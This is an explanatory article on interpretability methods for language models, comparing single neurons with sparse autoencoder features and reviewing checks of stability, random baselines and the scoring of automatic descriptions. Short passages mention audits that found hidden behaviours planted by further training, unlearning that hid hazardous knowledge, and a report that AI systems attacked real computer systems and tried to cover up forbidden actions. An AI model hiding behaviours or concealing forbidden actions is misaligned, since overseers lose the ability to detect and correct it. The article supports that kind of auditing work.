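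Arora and colleagues' second test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to infer Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

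These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons behave roughly as described. But the six-group diagram covers less than a tenth of the neurons found, and the researchers chose those partly because they were easy to read. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Unlike a neuron circuit, an SAE circuit of the same size also has reconstruction error, which must be either included in the circuit or left out.

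### Whether descriptions predict what neurons do

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each MLP layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

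They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes* according to how it interacts with earlier and later neurons. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect, but some were truly polysemantic.

A grouping method might find a few neat modes in almost anything, so Tigges and colleagues also applied the analysis to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The case for neurons as special units depends on how far they outperform these baselines, because having few modes would be unremarkable if random directions had equally few.

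AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in four ways:

| Test | What the description has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Let another model predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Mode classification | Identify which of the neuron's modes is involved | Used to check the separate modes |
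| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token well enough to replace the neuron | Recovers 73% of the damage that is possible to repair |
| Input synthesis | Guide the writing of new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. A vague description of the Colorado neuron, such as "American places", could do well against random passages but fail on passages about Utah. Simulation is harder than detection. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible simulation would undo 0.08 of that increase. A score of 73% then means that the description undoes about 0.058, so the loss remains 0.042 higher than with the original neuron. The 73% score also applies only to strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found descriptions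 most precise.

Input synthesis gives the most convincing evidence that a description fits more than the examples it came from, because the agents had to produce new examples. It doesn't rule out that other, unrelated inputs also activate the neuron.

### Judging a neuron by its output

Most earlier work studied what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output (the tool is called John the Ripper). Its automatic description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention the name.

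Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's vector *w* with the *J-lens*, a method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the words the model produces then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Applying it to *w* gives a list of the words the neuron makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

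The architecture guarantees part of this consistency, because a neuron can add only *w* or its opposite, whatever input activates it. The experiment tests whether *w* itself mixes unrelated concepts, and the answer depends on how much the J-lens can detect. The J-lens has entries only for single tokens, its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and it misses most of what the model represents. A vector could therefore carry a second concept that the J-lens doesn't detect.

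Shone and Dunlap also address two reasons for avoiding neurons. They report that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, although researchers had thought that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. Researchers had also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they report that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

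The same neuron can therefore pass one test and fail the other. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method in which several AI agents refine descriptions by checking them against a neuron's activations, still classifies many neurons as polysemantic because it relies on their inputs. It reports that forcing a single description onto such a neuron makes the description vague. The right test depends on the question. The neuron's output is the better guide to why the model wrote "John". An auditor who wants to detect password cracking needs to check the inputs, because the same neuron would give false alarms on text about Bible study.

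### Detecting concepts and steering models

One can also compare units by how well they work. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, used models from Google's Gemma 2 family for two tasks. One was detecting whether a text contains a concept. The other was *steering*, changing a model's behaviour so that its answers include the concept, usually by altering its activations. Simple directions such as the difference of means did best at detection, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

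AxBench's tasks suit methods that start from a named concept and labelled examples. The main advantage of an SAE is that it can help researchers find concepts nobody thought to name, which AxBench doesn't measure. The result still weakens the case for SAEs, because people often justify them by the practical uses that AxBench tests. Wu and Arora also led the study of neuron circuits, so the two results don't come from independent groups.

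In *Part 2* of their work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on similar tasks. They chose the neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and its J-lens word list, but no labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Both studies therefore support using labelled examples for detection. Because the studies used different tests, they don't show whether neurons or SAE features are better.

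Neurons are also useful when a developer trains a model further, because the original and retrained models have the same neurons and an auditor can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models that had gained hidden behaviours through further training, and it helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

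### Objections to the revival

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that networks are easy to interpret. This is less of a worry because two groups without that particular interest reached compatible conclusions: Arora and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, and Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic. But the more specific figures, such as the 90% share and the 2.9% rise in loss, come only from Goodfire.

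One group has tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. Writing on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's figures for sparsity come from a single model. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

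| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, to 286,000. That is too many for a person to read to understand one token. Part of the increase may come from how the limit is set, since larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of the loss stricter for them. The result is consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, because those account for one narrow behaviour and preserving everything a model predicts requires far more neurons.

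The 92.2% figure also excludes neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token in the model Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model and says the result may not hold there.

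Another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), questions the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters argues that interpretability is meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should test neurons on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. The post asks for these tests but doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such texts. The tests matter most to an auditor, who would want a description to hold when someone is trying to misuse the model. Neither post had received a reply in its comments. inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to respond and plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next.

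### Anthropic's move away from full decomposition

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of dividing a model into parts. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularise SAEs, announced that it was giving this work less weight. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

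Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. As models solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, people who read only the written reasoning may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the team now spends more time investigating why particular incidents happened. It wants to use interpretability to catch such behaviour as it occurs and to predict how training will affect future models.

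These reasons change what a unit has to achieve, but they aren't evidence that full decomposition is impossible or that neurons are better than learned directions. An investigator who wants to know what a model was "thinking" during one incident needs a few relevant concepts quickly, not a complete list. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

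### When to use each unit

If someone can name a concept and give examples of it, a direction learned from labelled examples is usually the best choice, especially for detection. A bank that wants to know whether a passage mentions a customer's age has no reason to search through millions of SAE features. It still has to check that the direction represents age rather than something correlated with age in the examples.

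Single neurons are a sensible first choice for tracing how a language model produced a particular output, because the model computes with them directly and they leave no reconstruction error. They are also convenient for comparing a model before and after further training, and for detection or steering when there are no labels. Reading what a neuron adds shows what it does, but using it as a detector also requires checking everything that activates it.

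SAEs are most useful for finding unexpected concepts in places where there are no neurons to read. One such place is the residual stream, which is the sum of many layers' outputs and whose individual coordinates need not be meaningful. An SAE may also find a concept spread over many neurons that each contribute only a little. When training an SAE on an MLP layer, Arora and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the layer's own neurons to find out whether the SAE was worth training.

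## Checking that the concepts are stable and were learned by the model

Before naming an extracted concept, a researcher should check whether the same method finds it again when run with a different random seed. If it doesn't, the concept may be an artifact of the seed. The researcher should also run the method on an untrained network. A concept that appears there too may be real, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned. Most of the research on both checks concerns SAEs.

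### Why two runs can disagree

Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two different dictionaries can rebuild them:

| Activation | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly without negative amounts, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction error or the constraints of NMF. But if (1, 0) stands for stripes and (0, 1) for grass, the second dictionary contains "stripes with some grass" and "grass with some stripes", which would give a different explanation.

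The only reason to choose one dictionary over the other is a preference for sparse codes. The first dictionary uses six non-zero amounts and the second uses four. The penalty in an SAE's training objective would also favour the second, because with all directions scaled to length 1, its amounts add up to about 6, compared with 8 for the first.

The sparser dictionary may be the wrong one. If stripes and grass were separate causes that happened to appear together in all three photographs, the first dictionary would be correct. A bigger dictionary that also included the direction (1, 1) could be sparser still, because each activation would need only one entry, even though (1, 1) is a mixture of the other two entries.

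### How many features two runs share

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that their SAE training was robust to the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between seeds. They trained two top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

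Features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them one to one across the two dictionaries, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. The share was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The threshold isn't especially strict, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart.

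Adding runs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. Paulo and Belrose think earlier studies found more agreement because they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which are less sensitive to the seed.

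A feature can have a convincing description and still not recur in another SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would have missed the legal feature.

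In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one chosen run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. About 52% of features were *stable*, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5%. The average feature recurred in roughly three quarters of runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the matching rule compared only decoder directions and the model and dictionary size were different.

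Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also concerned spelling more often, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Losing the unstable features would not matter much for a summary of what GPT-2 usually does, but it could matter more to an auditor looking for a rare fault, because a low average effect doesn't rule out a large effect on a few inputs.

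### How the dictionary's size changes the answer

Even if every run agreed, the result could depend on the number of features the researcher chose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2.

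Completeness was tested by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing information, and if it got worse, the new feature duplicated information already there. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one.

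A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features may be less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary, even though the six features are simpler building blocks.

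To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, in effect testing whether a few simpler directions could rebuild each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

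However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of each feature was not a mixture of these parts. The result also describes only the geometry of the directions, so GPT-2 might still use "Einstein" as a single unit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. This is sensible for a task such as detecting a topic, but it doesn't help someone who wants a complete list of the model's concepts.

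### When the data determine the concepts

A set of possible explanations is *identifiable* if any two explanations in it that predict the same distribution of activations contain the same concepts, apart from trivial differences such as their order or scale. Squires and Ravikumar use their framework to rederive two classical results about which assumptions guarantee identifiability.

One result relies on sparsity. It assumes that every activation is an exact weighted sum of concept directions, that at most *s* concepts are present at once, and that the data cover all combinations of up to *s* concepts in varying amounts. It also assumes that any 2*s* of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The reason for the number 2*s* is easiest to see for a fixed dictionary *D*. If two codes *z* and *z′* gave the same activation, then

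$$D^{\top}(z - z') = 0$$

The two codes each have at most *s* non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2*s*. Any 2*s* directions are independent, so they can add up to zero only if every amount is zero, which means the two codes must be the same. A longer argument shows that the dictionary is unique too. The two-neuron example doesn't meet the independence condition. Rebuilding (1, 1) takes two directions, so *s* = 2 and any four directions would have to be independent, which is impossible in two dimensions.

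Ordinary SAE training does not enforce independence. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it afterwards, but an exact check is impractical for a large dictionary. A faster test uses μ, the largest absolute similarity between any two directions, because any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions must be independent. This test is too weak for dictionaries like those of Gerasimov and colleagues. With 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute similarity of 0.035 or more. The test can therefore guarantee independence for sets of at most 29 directions, which is enough for only 14 active features, and those SAEs used 64. The concepts might still be unique, but this test could not confirm it.

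The other result assumes statistical independence instead of sparsity. The data determine the concepts if they vary independently, there are no more concepts than neurons, and at most one concept follows a bell curve. The last condition is needed because two independent bell curves with equal spread form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the data don't determine which directions are the concepts. These assumptions rarely suit concept extraction, because concepts such as snow and ski slopes do not vary independently and the limit on the number of concepts excludes superposition.

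Even when the data determine the right set of concepts, training may not find it. An SAE's loss has many *local optima*, solutions that no small change can improve, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between random seeds to them.

### Making the concepts more stable

One remedy for this instability is to restrict where the directions can lie. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the dataset could also greatly change the dictionary of an SAE trained on an image model. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. An archetypal SAE requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the directions inside the region that the data occupy.

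In the two-neuron example, that region is the triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which excludes the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only pair inside the triangle that can rebuild all three activations without negative amounts is (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the ambiguity disappears. But if pure stripes and pure grass were the true concepts, the restriction would rule them out because no photograph showed either one alone. The restriction therefore increases stability but could exclude concepts that appear only in mixtures.

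The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, including *JumpReLU*, which learns a cut-off for each feature, and *hierarchical top-k*, which trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features. *Explained variance* is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average activation.

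| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstruct the activations better have fewer stable features. Even with longer training, about 8% of top-k features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

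Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to recur, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary top-k SAE. However, the method requires training several SAEs to get one, and some features became less stable again during the final training.

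Some of the instability may come from treating each direction as a separate concept. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical feature from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. If a network represents the varieties of grass in a plane, each run may find the plane but pick different directions within it. A researcher could then report the plane as the concept, as MCD does. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

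### What an untrained network yields

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the original *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. They also used the models before training. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh random numbers for each token, so the same word was represented differently every time.

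A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature. In many settings, features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. The control scored near chance.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and subjects are absent from any given passage. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, *h* = *D*ᵀ*z*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

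$$Wh = (WD^{\top})z$$

The sparse code *z* is the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE could find a clear feature for the word "the" in a network that has learned nothing. Real networks contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure through these steps and may even strengthen it. They do not claim to know which effect explains their main result.

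The features from trained and random models did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas those from trained models covered more tokens in later layers. The average description score doesn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

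Stability may distinguish trained models from randomly initialised ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score highly. The comparison used only one model, so it is unclear how widely the result holds. Even in a trained model, a stable feature could represent just a single token, which would reveal little about what the model does with that token.

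### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a sum of an average of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

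These data nearly meet the sparsity conditions for a unique answer, because sets of up to 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be independent. The failure therefore probably comes from training rather than ambiguity. Reconstruction is good despite the failure because the most common 9% of the directions account for about 59% of all the activity. When every direction was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none.

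For real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and fixed, while the firing thresholds and the directions are learned.

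They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The probing test measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. For one common type of SAE, the results were:

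| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.69 on probing against 0.72 for trained SAEs, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predict a feature's activity. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing, and all 30 for explained variance.

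The baselines are also only partly random. A soft-frozen direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real concept's direction perpendicular to it, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to that concept. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore still learn a lot, and its good editing score mainly shows that imprecise directions can do well on the test.

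Freezing the decoder is not much of a handicap on tests that depend only on when a feature fires, because the encoder is still fully trained. Freezing the encoder is a greater handicap on those tests, and the trained SAE had a clearer lead over that baseline. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, but that is still enough of them to be a reason not to present a few well-described features as proof that an SAE works.

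Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results support that narrower claim, because a probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of learned concepts when random directions score 0.69. The soft-frozen baseline would fail a stability test. If two runs each bent a random direction towards the same concept as far as the baseline allows, the two directions would have a similarity of only about 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.7.

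### A short protocol

The following checks suit most extraction methods, although the last applies only to SAEs:

1. Repeat the extraction with several seeds, then with a different sample of inputs. Two runs are too few, because a concept that recurs half the time has an even chance of appearing in the second.
2. For each concept, record the share of runs that contain a match, using a similarity threshold chosen in advance.
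3. If a group of concepts does not recur, check whether the runs agree on the subspace it spans. If they do, report the subspace instead of the individual directions.
4. Change the number of concepts and note which ones split, merge or disappear.
5. Run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with randomised weights, keeping their original spread. Compare the concepts themselves as well as their average scores, since the random copy may yield only simple ones.
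6. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues advise judging the gap on each measure separately and using several seeds to see whether it holds.

The researcher should report these results for each concept as well as for the whole dictionary. If "snow" recurs in 19 of 20 runs and has no counterpart in the randomised model, it is worth naming and testing further. If it recurs in only 3 of 20, the researcher can still investigate it, but should not list it among the model's concepts without other evidence, such as an experiment showing that removing it changes the output.

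## Naming the concepts and scoring the names

Researchers have to name each concept themselves, even one that recurs in every run. They usually run a probe dataset through the model, sort the inputs by how far their activations lie along the concept's direction, and look at the top 20 or so. If nearly all of them show snow, the researcher names the concept "snow". Neurons and SAE features are named the same way, so research on descriptions of one kind of unit mostly applies to the others.

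### Why the strongest examples can mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The examples that activated one neuron most strongly looked like song titles in one dataset and dates in another. Anyone who read only one of these lists would have confidently chosen a simple name that missed most of what the neuron does. Mixtures of several neurons were misleading in the same way, and random directions looked about as meaningful as the neurons.

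One cause is that any collection of text covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. Suppose a direction responds to short phrases with capital letters. Its strongest examples would be song titles in a collection of music reviews, and entries such as "Monday 4 June" in a calendar of events. The other cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space, so the ones farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the model doesn't use that direction. Reading the top examples from several datasets guards against the first problem. Naming some random directions by the same procedure shows how serious the second one is.

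A feature's strongest examples can also differ from its weaker ones. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe more than 500 SAE features, either from their strongest examples or from a sample across the whole range of activations. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many passages that activated it weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of these passages but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

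A list of top examples also leaves out the inputs on which the neuron does not fire. If a neuron fires only on dogs, every picture on its list shows an animal, so "animal" fits the list as well as "dog". To reject "animal", the researcher has to see that the neuron does not fire on pictures of other animals, such as cats and horses.

### Letting a language model write and check the names

Nobody can read examples for millions of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the reading and describing for neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activation marked on each token and asked for a short description. Given only that description and some passages, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and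 actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers call this method *simulation scoring*.

OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit either case.

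A score of 0.8 turned out to be weak evidence that a description is accurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them in new sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, didn't fire on one sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about the Declaration of Independence. The test is demanding because it counts any activation above zero, while the original score concentrated on strong ones, but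 someone who reads "days of the week" would still expect the neuron to fire on Thursday.

The original score missed these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the passages. They used ten per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If 1% of passages contain it, the chance of that is

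$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 0.05$$

so the wrong description would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

Simulation is also expensive, because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests. In *detection*, the scoring model reads a description and several passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model picks out the passages where the marks are in the right place. A third test, *embedding*, uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each passage. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions:

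| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, the description "the word *bank*" would do well at fuzzing, because it identifies the right token. It would do worse at detection if the non-activating passages included some that use "bank" in the financial sense. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. Detection scores also depend on the choice of non-activating passages. Goodfire's 95% score, for example, was measured against random text.

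### How the choice of score changes the verdict

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and a description picks out 50 of those 100 and nothing else. It is right about 9,950 passages, so its *accuracy* is 99.5%. Its *precision*, the share of the chosen passages on which the neuron fires, is 100%. Its *recall*, the share of the neuron's passages that it finds, is only 50%. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall:

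$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The 99.5% accuracy is nearly meaningless, because predicting that the neuron never fires would be 99% accurate. Accuracy is even less informative for the many SAE features that fire far less often than this neuron.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two checks to find out which scores are reliable. Both begin with a description that fits a neuron well, in the form of a list of the inputs to which it applies. The *missing-labels* check removes a random half of the list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra-labels* check adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. For the neuron in the example,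 starting from a perfect description, the results would be:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result in the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.0% | Failed both |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | Failed missing labels |
| Recall | 50% | 100% | Failed extra labels |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passed |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passed |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | Passed |

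Accuracy falls slightly here, but the drop is smaller for neurons that fire less often. If the neuron fired on only 10 of the passages, losing half the labels would lower accuracy by 0.0005. To pass Oikarinen and colleagues' test, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons.

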